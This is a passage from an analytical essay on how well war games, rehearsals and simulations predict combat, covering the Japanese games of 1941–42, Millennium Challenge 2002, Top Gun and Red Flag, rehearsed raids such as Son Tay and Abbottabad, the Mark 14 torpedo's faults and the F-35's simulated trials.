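Combat was the most realistic source of lessons, and the Japanese forces had plenty of it in China from 1937. The navy sent bombers far inland without escort, and Chinese fighters shot down many of them. The navy quickly adopted fighter escorts, and its need for one with a longer range led to the Zero. The navy did not add armour or puncture-resistant fuel tanks, because their weight would have reduced range, the first priority in its doctrine. The Japanese army learned even less from its defeat by Soviet forces at Nomonhan, on the Mongolian border. Officers reviewed the battle thoroughly,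 but the army paid little attention to findings that conflicted with its faith in fighting spirit. It also lacked the money to act on most of them.

### The Japanese games of 1941 and 1942

In the summer of 1941 the Japanese government received an accurate forecast of its defeat. The government's new Total War Research Institute had about 35 promising young officials, officers and businessmen play a cabinet deciding on war with the United States. They concluded that Japan would win at first, but that the war would drag on and Japan would lose merchant ships faster than it could build them. Eventually the Soviet Union would join the war and Japan would be defeated. They presented this to the real cabinet in late August. According to the best-known account, published by the journalist Naoki Inose in 1983 and based on interviews with surviving members, the army minister, Hideki Tojo, dismissed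 it as a desk exercise. He reportedly told them that wars depend on things nobody foresees, and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either.

Tojo's objection, much like Moltke's, was a fair general point about games, but it was a bad reason for going to war because unforeseen events can favour either side. The forecast also didn't depend on predicting any particular battle. By O'Neil's figures, the American economy was about seven times the size of Japan's, and a long war gave that difference time to matter. A game may well predict supplies and production, which change slowly, more reliably than it predicts who wins a battle.

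The other famous Japanese game took place in early May 1942 aboard the battleship *Yamato*, a month before the Battle of Midway. In the traditional story, the players lost carriers, the umpires cancelled the losses to please their superiors, and the real battle then went the same way. *War Game Raises Questions*, an October 2002 column from the U.S. Naval Institute, repeats this version and calls the game "eerily prescient".

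The details come mainly from a book by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, published in English in 1955. Okumiya, the umpire, rolled the dice and ruled that American bombers from Midway had scored nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who ran the game, cut the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*, and later let *Kaga* return for the next phase.

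This is weaker evidence than the story suggests. *Shattered Sword* (2005), by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, uses Japanese records to show that Fuchida's account of the battle was wrong on central points, including his claim that the carriers were five minutes from launching their own attack when the Americans struck. That does not disprove Okumiya's story about the dice, but it is a reason to be cautious about his and Fuchida's book. Ugaki's ruling was also closer to what happened than the dice were. On 4 June the aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without scoring a hit, and it was dive bombers from American carriers that sank them.

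The same book describes a more important exchange at the game. Someone asked what the Japanese carriers would do if American carriers appeared on their flank while their aircraft were away attacking Midway. The staff officer's answer was so vague that there seemed to be no plan. Ugaki warned that the fleet should give the possibility more thought, and Japan later lost the battle in that situation.

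Earlier games had also played a part. According to O'Neil, they suggested that carriers should operate together in one formation, and the fighting in China seemed to confirm this. Massed carriers brought Japan six months of victories. But at Midway the formation had no warning radar, weak anti-aircraft guns and no good system for directing defending fighters, and it lost three carriers to a single attack. O'Neil blames the navy for thinking almost entirely about attacking.

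### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most disputed modern war game is Millennium Challenge, which US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Congress had ordered an experiment with both live and simulated forces. The game took two years to develop and cost $250 million. Some 13,500 service members took part at 17 simulation sites and nine live training areas. Engineers linked 42 models to simulate the battlefield. The scenario pitted Blue, a projected US force of 2007, against Red, a Gulf power resembling Iran or Iraq. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept that relied on speed, precise attacks and superior information.

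Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with most of the senior officials. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led 350 people on the Blue side. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who was sceptical of the new concepts, led 90 on the Red side. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had picked him as a devious opponent and announced beforehand that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

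Blue opened with an ultimatum whose demands included surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Once the US carrier group was in range, he launched missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the ships. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis missile defences and sank 19 ships, including the carrier and five amphibious vessels. Van Riper said the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

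Blue had missed clear warnings. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), quotes a July intelligence summary in which Blue's analysts noted that Red seemed to be practising a simultaneous missile attack on a major US ship. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft planned for the strike flew a rehearsal over land, and Van Riper saw no reaction from Blue.

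Kernan told the control group, which ran the game, to refloat the fleet. The controllers' final count was four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious vessel. Van Riper wrote that they had reached this count by working backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue, and that they adjusted air and land losses the same way for the rest of the exercise.

The controllers also restricted what Red could do. Red could not start a fight at night, but rules issued on 29 July allowed Blue's land forces to do so. From that day, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to his chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. Red could not shoot at the transport aircraft bringing in Blue's troops, and the director refused Van Riper's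 request to use chemical weapons. When Blue could not assemble enough force to take four defended islands, the controllers had Red surrender two of them. Blue never found the Red commander in the simulation, so the controllers scripted his location until a raid killed him as scheduled. Blue also used equipment that did not exist yet, and its ships fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy could have had by 2007.

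Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser. His complaints soon reached the newspapers, and senior officers denied rigging the exercise. U.S. Joint Forces Command later conceded much of his case. In a passage that Zenko quotes from its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the command wrote that controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. The report's summary nevertheless describes the exercise as the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date.

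The organisers had a serious defence, which Kernan gave at a Pentagon press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real paratroops, marines and ships were waiting to take part, and he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. After a chemical attack in a real war, commanders would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed somewhere else, but they could do neither in the exercise, and stopping would have wasted the troops' time. Kernan considered the exercise an experiment on how headquarters plan and share information, in which winning mattered less than getting through each stage.

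He also disputed the sinking itself. The real ships had to keep to narrow lanes off the US coast to avoid commercial traffic. The software moved the simulated fleet to match them, which put it beside the enemy shore instead of beyond the horizon, where the Navy would normally fight. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated self-defence systems because the software was attacking civilian ships and aircraft.

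Van Riper's report addresses part of this. The retired naval officer who had assessed the damage removed every hit by an air-launched missile after it was discovered that Blue's missiles could not hit such missiles in the simulation. This took only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, off the list of losses. But the correction doesn't account for the fleet's position, so the figure of 19 ships is weak evidence of how a real carrier group would have fared. The controllers could have rerun the attack in simulation with the fleet over the horizon and its defences working. Kernan said he preferred simulation for such experiments because people can stop, reset and try again.

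The missed warnings are the better evidence against Blue's concepts because they don't depend on the ship models. Refloating the fleet was reasonable, since players can learn from a disaster and then carry on. Bell called the losses a great lesson, and in his later commands he set up at least 20 teams to play the enemy. After 29 July, Blue no longer faced an opponent who could win, so it was an error to treat what followed as a test of the concepts. Even so, Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts at the briefing and said the other two needed more work.

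### Omitted, altered or ignored

A war game can fail because it omits something, because its organisers alter it, or because nobody acts on its results. These failures need different remedies, and a more accurate simulator helps only with omissions.

The Newport games could not include the true range of Japan's best torpedo, because American officers did not know it. Better intelligence and live weapons trials can fill some gaps like this, and more computing helps with other problems, such as the slow turns. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026) describes the Naval War College's largest game so far, in which over 700 people played for nine 20-hour days and computer models helped decide the results of combat. Such models can work out a battle faster and more consistently than an umpire with dice, but they still need figures for how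 often each weapon hits.

Organisers can address the alteration of results through rules. They can keep the original result on record, disclose any resets or scripting, and leave the scripted parts out of the evaluation. They can also avoid using one event both to train troops on a fixed timetable and to test whether a concept works. Kernan overrode the simulation because of the live forces' timetable.

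Improving a game doesn't help if its sponsors ignore the results. Anderson and Dilegge, who both worked on the opposing side of Millennium Challenge, write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that smaller trials had already shown serious problems with the command's concepts. Independent analysts recommended abandoning the concepts, but the command kept them and stopped using the analysts. A failed live test is harder to dismiss than a failed desk exercise, though the Japanese army did disregard a lost battle.

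### Hindsight and memorable cases

These cases cannot show how often war games are right, because people remember the games that foretold a disaster and forget the ones that warned of disasters that never came. Suppose planners play one game before each of 100 operations, 20 of the operations end badly, and the games predict disaster 30 percent of the time regardless of the outcome. On average, the games will have predicted six of the 20 disasters. Historians could then cite six correct warnings from games that had no predictive value. To measure predictive value, researchers would need a complete list of games, with each prediction written down before the outcome was known.

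Hindsight also affects which part of a game people consider its prediction. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtains government records, publicised an article arguing that Millennium Challenge had foreshadowed the problems US forces met in Iraq from 2003, though those problems did not include losing a fleet. The United States then went to war with Iran itself on 28 February 2026. In June, an article in the *Iran War Series* (2026) from CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs, reported that Aegis ships had stopped nearly all the cruise missiles, drones and small boats sent against them. But Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March, and three months later it was still closed. Readers will think the game was wrong if they remember the 19 sunken ships, but right if they remember that a weaker force could deny the US Navy control of the Gulf.

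The Navy may also have done better in 2026 because officers had taken the lost game seriously. One article listed in Wargaming Weekly's *Is this the most controversial wargamer ever?* makes that claim in its title. The claim is plausible but hard to check, because Aegis also had 24 years of other improvements after the game. If it is true, the game's most useful warning now looks like a failed prediction because the Navy heeded it.

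Most of the witnesses also had something to defend. Nimitz was praising the college in front of its own students, Van Riper had lost control of his side, and Kernan was answering for a $250 million exercise. Secrecy makes their accounts harder to check against the records. The National Security Archive requested Van Riper's report in 2013, and the Pentagon did not release part of it until 2024.

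## Combat results of rehearsed and unrehearsed forces

The effects of training are better documented than those of war games, because air forces count the aircraft they shoot down and lose. During the Vietnam War, one American service changed how it prepared its fighter crews and another did not, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of rehearsed and unrehearsed forces in combat. The crews rehearsed only in a loose sense, since they practised a type of fight rather than a specific planned operation.

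### Top Gun and its critics

Between 1965 and 1968, the US Navy and the US Air Force each shot down about two North Vietnamese MiG fighters for every aircraft they lost to MiGs. A halt in the bombing of North Vietnam then almost stopped air combat until 1972. During the halt the Navy opened a fighter weapons school, known as Top Gun, where crews of its F-4 Phantoms fought mock battles against smaller aircraft that performed like MiGs. The Air Force also flew the Phantom, but it concentrated on improving its equipment.

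In 1970–73 the Navy's kill ratio was 12.5 to 1 and the Air Force's was 2 to 1, according to *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board called the air war one of the best experiments ever conducted in warfare, though unintentional, and concluded that Top Gun had caused the change. Barry Watts, a defence analyst quoted in *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* (2008), thought it was about as close to a controlled experiment as real combat could get.

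The board trusted the result because American pilots had shot down 110 aircraft in the first period and 74 in the second. Those totals combine the Navy and the Air Force, which *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020) separates for January 1972 to January 1973. Navy Phantoms shot down 24 MiGs and lost 2 aircraft, while the Air Force shot down 48 and lost 24. Because the Navy lost so few aircraft, two more losses would have halved its 12-to-1 ratio.

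Chance alone is unlikely to explain Angevine's figures. The Navy won 24 of its 26 decisive combats (those in which somebody was shot down), and the Air Force won 48 of 72. If the services had been equally good and each combat independent, a result this favourable to the Navy would occur less than 1% of the time.

Historians disagree about the figures, however. Hankins's history thesis on the F-4, *The Phantom Menace* (2013), uses a different list of losses. His figures for the bombing campaigns of May to December 1972 add up to 19 MiGs for 6 Navy Phantoms and 43 MiGs for 29 Air Force ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two services' ratios about one time in nine. He records three Navy Phantoms lost in the air battles of 10 May, whereas William Sayers, a former intelligence analyst writing for HistoryNet in 2018, records none. Such disputes are probably about whether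 a MiG or a ground-launched missile hit the aircraft. North Vietnamese claims would lower the American ratios further. POGO's *Reforming America's Overhyped Airpower* cites an aviation writer's view that MiG-21s, the most advanced MiGs in the war, shot down almost two American aircraft for each one lost, but its source is a private email.

The size of the Navy's improvement also depends on which count is used. The table includes ratios from Hankins's later article *#AirWarVietnam* (From Balloons to Drones) and rough ratios derived from Sayers's totals.

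| Count | Navy ratio before Top Gun | Navy ratio after | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Science Board | 2 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 | about 6 times |
| Sayers | about 3.4 to 1 | about 8.3 to 1 | about 2.4 times |
| Hankins, thesis | 1.6 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 2 times |
| From Balloons to Drones | 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 2 times |

Some recovery was likely even without Top Gun, because the Navy founded the school after an unusually bad spell, and performance tends to move back towards its average. With Sayers's totals, which cover the whole war, chance would produce an improvement this large about one time in six.

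The two services also fought in different conditions. Air Force bombers flew from Thailand and approached overland, so North Vietnamese controllers saw them early and could steer MiGs in behind them. Navy aircraft came in from the sea, with radar ships behind them. Sayers reports that 65 percent of Air Force losses were aircraft fighting from a defensive position, compared with 20 percent of Navy and Marine losses. The usual kill ratios also count every type of aircraft lost to a MiG, including a rescue helicopter. For Phantoms sent to hunt MiGs, the ratio was 8.7 to 1 for the Navy in the Top Gun years and 5.5 to 1 for the Air Force over the whole war.

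The two services also faced different opponents. On 10 May 1972 the Navy shot down eight MiGs, a third of its total for the year, and seven of them were older MiG-17s. The North Vietnamese then largely withdrew the MiG-17 and used MiG-21s for supersonic ambushes. These were hard to carry out against aircraft coming from the sea, and the Air Force faced most of them. Hankins adds that North Vietnamese pilots chose Air Force formations partly because the Navy had become more dangerous. If so, the Navy faced easier conditions later in 1972 partly because it had improved.

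A pilot who does not know that a MiG is behind him cannot use his training. Postwar analysts found that the crews of 81 percent of the American aircraft lost in air combat were unaware of the attack or noticed it too late. In August 1972 the Air Force opened Teaball, a control centre that combined radar data with intercepted enemy radio traffic and warned pilots directly. Hankins concludes that Top Gun worked but Teaball worked better. By his count, Air Force Phantoms shot down 18 MiGs and lost 20 aircraft from May to July, then shot down 21 and lost 6 from August to October.

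Hankins's comparison has the same weakness as the board's, because other things changed that August. The Air Force began daily reviews of its missions, Navy pilots trained at Top Gun flew practice fights against its crews, and North Vietnam was running short of serviceable aircraft and disciplined pilots. Better evidence for Teaball is that the Air Force lost six aircraft to MiGs after the centre opened, and Angevine notes that at least three of them were lost while the centre was out of action.

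Angevine lists other differences between the Air Force and the Navy. The Air Force sent crews home after a year or 100 missions and replaced them with less experienced ones. As a result, its pilots facing MiGs averaged 240 hours in their type of aircraft by June 1968, down from more than 500 in 1965. Navy crews returned for several tours. The Navy also had a better heat-seeking missile, which scored 23 kills in 50 firings in 1972, while the Air Force's newest version scored 4 in 31 attempts.

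Top Gun was a smaller program than its reputation suggests. Hankins (2018) writes that its instructors spent 1971 expecting the Navy to close it. The Navy's two aces, Randy Cunningham and William Driscoll, were not graduates, although their squadron had taken a short course based on the school's teaching. More than 200 naval aviators had attended the full course by mid-1972, and graduates taught their squadrons what they had learned.

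Training was probably one reason the Navy improved on every count and did better than the Air Force in 1972. Geography cannot explain much of the improvement over time, since the carriers had been in the same gulf before 1969. Training also affected how crews used their equipment. Top Gun instructors told students to avoid the unreliable radar-guided Sparrow missile, and Navy crews scored 23 of their 24 kills with the heat-seeking Sidewinder. Air Force crews kept trusting the Sparrow and scored 30 of their 48 kills with it. When interviewers asked Air Force Phantom crews after the war why the Navy had done better, they ranked its training first. A doubling is a safer estimate of the improvement than a sixfold rise, and an unknown part of it came from better missiles and the jamming of enemy radio.

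### How combat training centres work

The missiles' record also shows that live tests without a realistic opponent predict combat performance poorly. Before the war, operational tests predicted that the Sparrow would hit 71 percent of the time and the Sidewinder 65 percent. From 1965 to 1968, fewer than 9 percent of the Sparrows fired and about 15 percent of the early Sidewinders brought down an aircraft. According to Angevine, almost all the test targets were drones flying at high altitude without manoeuvring, many with artificially strengthened radar echoes. Technicians handled the test missiles with unusual care, and when one failed, testers blamed maintenance or a badly run test instead of the design.

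Top Gun's method, which the Air Force and Army later adopted, pits trainees against an independent opposing force that fights back, imitating the enemy's tactics and, as far as possible, its equipment. Instruments on the range record where everyone went and who fired at whom. Afterwards, instructors replay the fight and tell the trainees frankly what they did wrong. Everyone expects the trainees to fail at first. An Air & Space Forces Magazine article reported that the opposing force at the Army's National Training Center in California rarely lost a battle. By contrast, controllers in Millennium Challenge 2002 protected the side whose concepts were being tested.

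The recordings matter because pilots remember the same dogfight differently. Locke writes in *Air Superiority at Red Flag* (2009) that crews once needed hours to reconstruct a mission and argued over the sequence of events. With a record of every aircraft's position, crews can now look for the cause of a mistake and correct it the next day.

Such training is expensive and dangerous. The Air Force cut its annual aircraft losses from 824 in 1951 to 262 in 1965, and kept them down partly by restricting manoeuvres and letting pilots practise only against their own type of aircraft. CSBA's *U.S. Combat Training, Operational Art and Strategic Competence* says that free-play exercises at first increased the risk of accidents, and that the services accepted this risk after Vietnam. Realistic rehearsal therefore carries some of the danger of a live test.

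### Red Flag and the first ten missions

The Air Force began its own large exercise, Red Flag, in Nevada in 1975. Its founders knew of research showing that most combat losses occurred in a pilot's first ten missions. They wanted to give every pilot the experience of those missions without the deaths.

Older research by the analyst Herbert Weiss had found a similar pattern. A novice had less than an even chance of winning his first decisive combat, while a pilot with five victories had a 95 percent chance of winning the next. Weiss thought the difference came from selection, with the best pilots surviving and the rest dying. Selection alone can produce a large difference. Suppose half of all pilots win 90 percent of their fights, the other half win 50 percent, and no one improves with experience. New pilots will win 70 percent of their fights on average. Pilots who have won five in a row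 will average 88 percent, because nearly all of them will be from the better half.

If selection alone explained Weiss's pattern, Red Flag would not make pilots better at combat. The Defense Science Board took Top Gun's results as proof that learning explains much of the pattern. Given the doubts about those results, they are better evidence that pilots can learn than of how much learning contributes to the pattern.

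Red Flag also has limits as a source of predictions. The pilots who play the enemy are allowed to use only the tactics that intelligence officers expect, and can seldom improvise. Locke worries that this teaches crews to trust intelligence too much. If the intelligence is wrong, both sides in the exercise share the error, as they would share a wrong assumption in a simulator. Nobody fears death as they would in combat, and safety rules sometimes prevent a pilot from making a full defensive manoeuvre. Referees judge missile hits by simple rules and count every hit on a fighter as a kill. Locke fitted a model of combat losses to records of 299 Red Flag missions, but warned that planners who used its exact values for a real war would probably make poor decisions.

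### Results at the National Training Center

Around 1987, well-trained Army units were more likely to win an engagement after two weeks at the National Training Center, by a factor of 30 for light infantry platoons, 15 for teams combining different arms and 5 for regiments and brigades. The Defense Science Board based these figures on 237 platoons, 58 teams and 428 larger units.

These figures all measure success at the centre, against its own opposing force and on its own ground. Part of the gain must come from learning that opponent's habits and that terrain, which may not help elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the board's factors refer to probability or odds. If they refer to probability, which cannot exceed 1, a thirtyfold rise would mean that platoons arrived with at most a 1-in-30 chance of winning. The board complained that the services rarely measured how well their training worked,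 and it called much of its own evidence anecdotal.

The board cited the 1991 Gulf War as evidence. It wrote that the Army had lost the first battle of every earlier war disastrously, but won this one overwhelmingly after a decade of using the centre. Training may well have helped, but the Army also had better equipment than Iraq and air superiority. In December 1990, a Pentagon office estimated that 210 fighters would be lost in the coming campaign. Locke puts the actual loss at 38 aircraft and suggests that the estimate was too high because its method came from planning for a war with the Soviet Union.

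### How quickly rehearsed skill fades

A force's results in rehearsal indicate its ability only for a limited time. In 1990 the Center for Naval Analyses reviewed 241 practice bombing runs by Navy F/A-18 pilots who had taken a course at Fallon, Nevada. The average miss distance fell from about 200 feet to about 60 after 14 hours of flying, and accuracy doubled in the first four hours. Within 45 days of leaving, the pilots were no more accurate than before the course. The Defense Science Board, which reported the study, cautioned that nobody had measured how accuracy declined during those 45 days. Forgetting is hard to measure because every test gives the pilot more practice.

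Navy strikes on Iraq in 1998 seemed to follow the same pattern. During training at Fallon, a carrier's aircrews had hit 30 percent of their targets in the first week and 70 percent in the third. In combat about four months later, they hit 40 percent on the first night and 70 percent on the third. The most likely explanation is that the crews had lost most of their skill but regained it in three nights instead of three weeks. The board admitted that this evidence was less clear-cut than the Vietnam comparison. The targets, weather or defences may have differed between nights, and the crews may have improved only because they were learning about Iraq.

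A successful live test can go out of date in the same way. In trials in 1972, crews fired the Army's TOW anti-tank missile at ranges of up to 3.75 kilometres. By 1988–90, units in training were using it at no more than about 1.5 kilometres, because the Army had not taught them to use its full range. The missile could still fly as far, but the test result no longer described what crews could do with it.

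### Three rehearsed raids

Before a raid, a force can rehearse the operation itself, often on a copy of the target.

In November 1970, 56 American soldiers flew into North Vietnam to free prisoners of war from a camp at Son Tay. Benjamin Schemmer's *The Raid* (1976) gives the best-known account. The force had practised for weeks on a full-sized mock-up in Florida, including what to do if one of its groups failed to arrive. During the raid, a helicopter landed the support group at the wrong compound, about 400 metres away. The others switched to the alternate plan they had rehearsed, while the support group fought its way out and rejoined them. Every American came home alive, but they found no prisoners, because the North Vietnamese had moved them in July. Rehearsal had prepared the soldiers to continue without one of their groups, but they could have learned that the camp was empty only through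 new information from Son Tay.

The attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in April 1980 failed before the rescue force reached the city. Eight helicopters were to meet transport aircraft at Desert One, a landing site in the Iranian desert, and the mission needed at least six of them to continue. Two dropped out on the way and a third arrived with a hydraulic fault, so the commanders called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck a transport aircraft and eight servicemen died.

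The official review, chaired by Admiral James Holloway, found that the parts of the force had trained at scattered sites and had never held a full dress rehearsal together. They had partially rehearsed the desert meeting in the western United States, with four helicopters and two transports. The planners had a serious reason to avoid a large rehearsal, which might have given away the secret. A complete rehearsal would probably have exposed the confusion over who was in charge at the landing site, and might have shown that eight helicopters left too little margin. It might not have exposed the problem of the fine dust clouds that surprised the helicopter crews over Iran, because a rehearsal in the United States would have included such dust only if the weather happened to produce it or the planners knew to look for it.

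The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011 succeeded after full rehearsals, but part of the mock-up was wrong. Nicholas Schmidle reported in *Getting Bin Laden* (2011), a *New Yorker* article, that the builders had used chain-link fencing for the compound's outer walls, which were actually high and solid. During rehearsals, the air pushed down by a hovering helicopter escaped through the fence. At Abbottabad, the walls trapped it and the air was warmer than expected, so one of the two assault helicopters lost lift and came down hard inside the compound. Schmidle had not interviewed the raiders, so this explanation is second-hand. The team climbed out unhurt and continued by other routes, and a reserve helicopter helped take them home.

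Three famous cases show what rehearsal can change, but not how often it helps. At Son Tay and Abbottabad, people who had practised together recovered within minutes from accidents that might have ended the operations. Their practice did not correct the false beliefs in the plans, that the prisoners were still at Son Tay and that a fence could stand in for the wall at Abbottabad. The fence was good enough for learning the way to each door, so nobody had reason to question it. Repeating the landing beside it would only have made the pilots more confident in a manoeuvre that the real walls made dangerous.

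## Weapons programmes that skipped or replaced live tests

At Abbottabad, the fence in the mock-up caused trouble because nobody had a reason to question it. Weapons developers run the same risk whenever they let something stand in for a warhead, a target or an enemy. The size of the risk depends on how much live data they have to check the stand-in against. The US Navy took its Mark 14 torpedo to war after almost no live firing. The F-35 fighter flew many live missions, but its hardest combat trials took place in a simulator. For its nuclear warheads, the United States relies on models that draw on data from more than 1,000 past explosions.

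### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's main submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy did not want to destroy them in tests or give up ships as targets. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, which designed, built and tested the Mark 14, fired it often, but with a liquid-filled exercise head in place of the warhead. The head expelled the liquid at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated and a boat could collect it. Before the war, nobody fired a production torpedo with a live warhead at a ship.

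*Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the torpedo had three separate faults and that the Navy took 21 months of war to find and fix them all.

The torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than its crew had set it. It controlled its depth by measuring water pressure, and the designers had moved the sensor back to the tapering tail. Water flowing past the tail lowered the pressure there, so the mechanism steered the torpedo down as if it were too shallow. A test with the torpedo held still in a pool would not have revealed the error. The warhead made the error worse. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, increased the charge from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of a stronger explosive, and the exercise heads no longer matched the warhead's weight.

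Newport missed the error because its depth recorder had the same one. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's own history of the war, explains that the recorder, like the depth control, took in water at a badly chosen point. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes through nets as an independent check, and the results contradicted the recorder. But nets hang crookedly in a current, so the testers trusted the recorder. Fleet exercises did not reveal the error either, because crews set practice torpedoes to pass under the target ship and never measured how far under.

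One warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired off California failed to work properly. Many had hit the bottom in 90 feet of water and came up with mud on their heads. The officer sent by the Bureau gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands.

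The second fault was in the magnetic exploder. A steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field, and the exploder was supposed to detect this and fire as the torpedo passed beneath the keel, where a ship has no armour. The surrounding water directs the blast upwards, so it can break the keel. Newport's main trial used about 100 instrumented shots near the equator and no live warheads. In 1939 the station reported unexplained premature explosions, and a visiting physicist told the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the device properly. In the war the exploder often fired before the torpedo was close enough to do damage.

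The third fault was in the contact exploder, which should have fired when the torpedo hit a hull. Its firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's path. In a square hit at 46 knots, the torpedo stopped so abruptly that the pin jammed. The square hits that Navy training recommended were therefore the most likely to fail. The design came from an exploder for torpedoes that travelled at about 30 knots, and the Bureau seems to have assumed that it would work at the higher speed.

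### How each fault hid the next

While torpedoes ran too deep, commanders could blame depth for every failure, since a torpedo far below the hull would neither hit the ship nor detect its magnetic field. In August 1942 crews began to allow for the depth error. More torpedoes reached their targets, but the number of sinkings did not rise. Many torpedoes now exploded just short of the hull. These explosions looked like hits through a periscope, so the contact exploder seemed to work. In June 1943 Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder, and crews could then see how many torpedoes hit a ship without exploding.

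Simple trials settled the questions of depth and contact. By June 1942, American submarines had fired about 800 torpedoes in combat. That month Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, had one of his submarines fire a torpedo at a net. The crew had set the torpedo to run at 10 feet, but it went through the net at 25. After two more shots the next day, his staff put the average error at 11 feet.

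The evidence about the contact exploder came from an accidental live test. On 24 July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large, unescorted Japanese whaling ship. Her captain moved to a textbook position 875 yards away and fired nine torpedoes, one after another, square at its side. None exploded. From the end of August, officers in Hawaii fired live torpedoes into a cliff and dropped sand-filled warheads from a crane at a height of 90 feet, so that they landed at the speed of a running torpedo. In square impacts 70 percent of the exploders failed, and half as many failed in glancing impacts. Submarines first carried torpedoes with new contact exploders on war patrol in September.

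The crane test was a good simulation, even without the sea, a ship or explosive, because it reproduced the speed and angle of impact. After *Tinosa*, the officers knew that those were the properties of a real hit they had to reproduce, which nobody had known in peacetime.

If 70 percent of square hits fail, the chance that three in a row succeed is 0.3³, or under 3 percent, so three live shots at an old hull would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The torpedoes would have cost about $30,000, compared with the $143,000 the Navy had set aside to develop the weapon. The head of the Navy once offered the Bureau an old destroyer due for scrapping, but he barred a live warhead and wanted the Bureau to pay for raising the ship if it sank by mistake, and the Bureau declined.

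The Bureau's history partly defends the torpedo, claiming that even before the depth problem was solved, the Mark 14 was getting better results than British or German torpedoes that attracted less criticism. Submarines were also short of torpedoes, so every test shot used up one that a captain wanted, but nine duds fired at one ship used up far more torpedoes than a test would have.

### The F-35's simulated battles

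The F-35 is a US stealth fighter designed to get past modern air defences, but no American test range could present enough of them. US law requires operational testing before a programme moves to full production, so planners split the required missions between real ranges and a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment. Test squadrons flew 89 missions over the ranges and left 64, or 42 percent of the required total, for the simulator.

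The live missions also relied on models. According to DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, US fighters played the enemy, and in some trials the organisers returned "dead" aircraft to the battle because they had too few aircraft. Nobody can safely fire real missiles at a piloted aircraft, so computers calculated each simulated missile's flight and removed aircraft that were "shot down". Other software put missile warnings on the F-35 pilot's display. It tracked every missile perfectly and could show a radar contact even when the pilot's radar was on standby. DOT&E thought this sometimes gave the F-35 an advantage, but nobody could measure how large it was without live missiles.

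In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots sit in F-35 cockpits with the full set of controls, inside domes that display the view outside the aircraft. Current or former military pilots fly the enemy aircraft from similar cockpits. Computers simulate the rest, including enemy radars and missile batteries, friendly aircraft, weapons and landscape. A software model called "F-35 In-a-Box" represents the F-35. In 31 of the missions, one group of F-35s attacked enemy fighters and air defences while another bombed ground targets. In 11 the pilots defended airspace against aircraft, and in 22 against cruise missiles.

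Pilots fly a simulator like this in real time, so it cannot produce millions of runs. Even if the F-35s had won all 31 attack missions, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that they fail less than about 9 percent of the time in the simulator. Simulation was still much quicker than flying. The team completed all 64 simulated missions in September 2023. Over Nevada, the team had needed more than eight months and 25 attempts to get 20 valid attack missions, and in 13 of those 20 it could not put up the formations it had planned, mainly because aircraft needed repairs.

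DOT&E concluded that, because of the number and quality of the simulated defences, the simulated missions were a more credible guide to success in battle than the live ones. This is the best official endorsement of simulation over live testing in any of these programmes, and it applies to a question that testers could not properly answer on the live ranges.

### What the flights supplied

The same report calls the live flights essential because the simulator's models are not detailed enough to predict how a radar or jammer will perform once installed in an aircraft. Engineers could measure that only in flights under realistic conditions, and they used the measurements to validate the models. DOT&E wrote that the simulated missions would not have been credible without data from the live missions and earlier development tests.

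Weapons also have to be tested with real releases. A simulated bomb has a realistic flight path, but the pilot does not have to power it up, no bay door has to open, and the aircraft does not carry the bomb's weight. The test teams therefore released 182 weapons and made 128 gun attacks. They found the gun could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation. One missile trial was delayed until June 2021 because the software had to be corrected first.

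The simulated F-35 also never broke down. In the year to September 2023, the American F-35 fleet was available for at least one type of mission 51 percent of the time, and it could perform all its missions 30 percent of the time. A commander who wants to know what 100 F-35s would achieve has to combine two results:

chance of success = chance that the aircraft is working × chance of success if it is working

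The simulator can help with the second factor. The first has to come from real aircraft and the people who maintain them.

### Why the simulator was late

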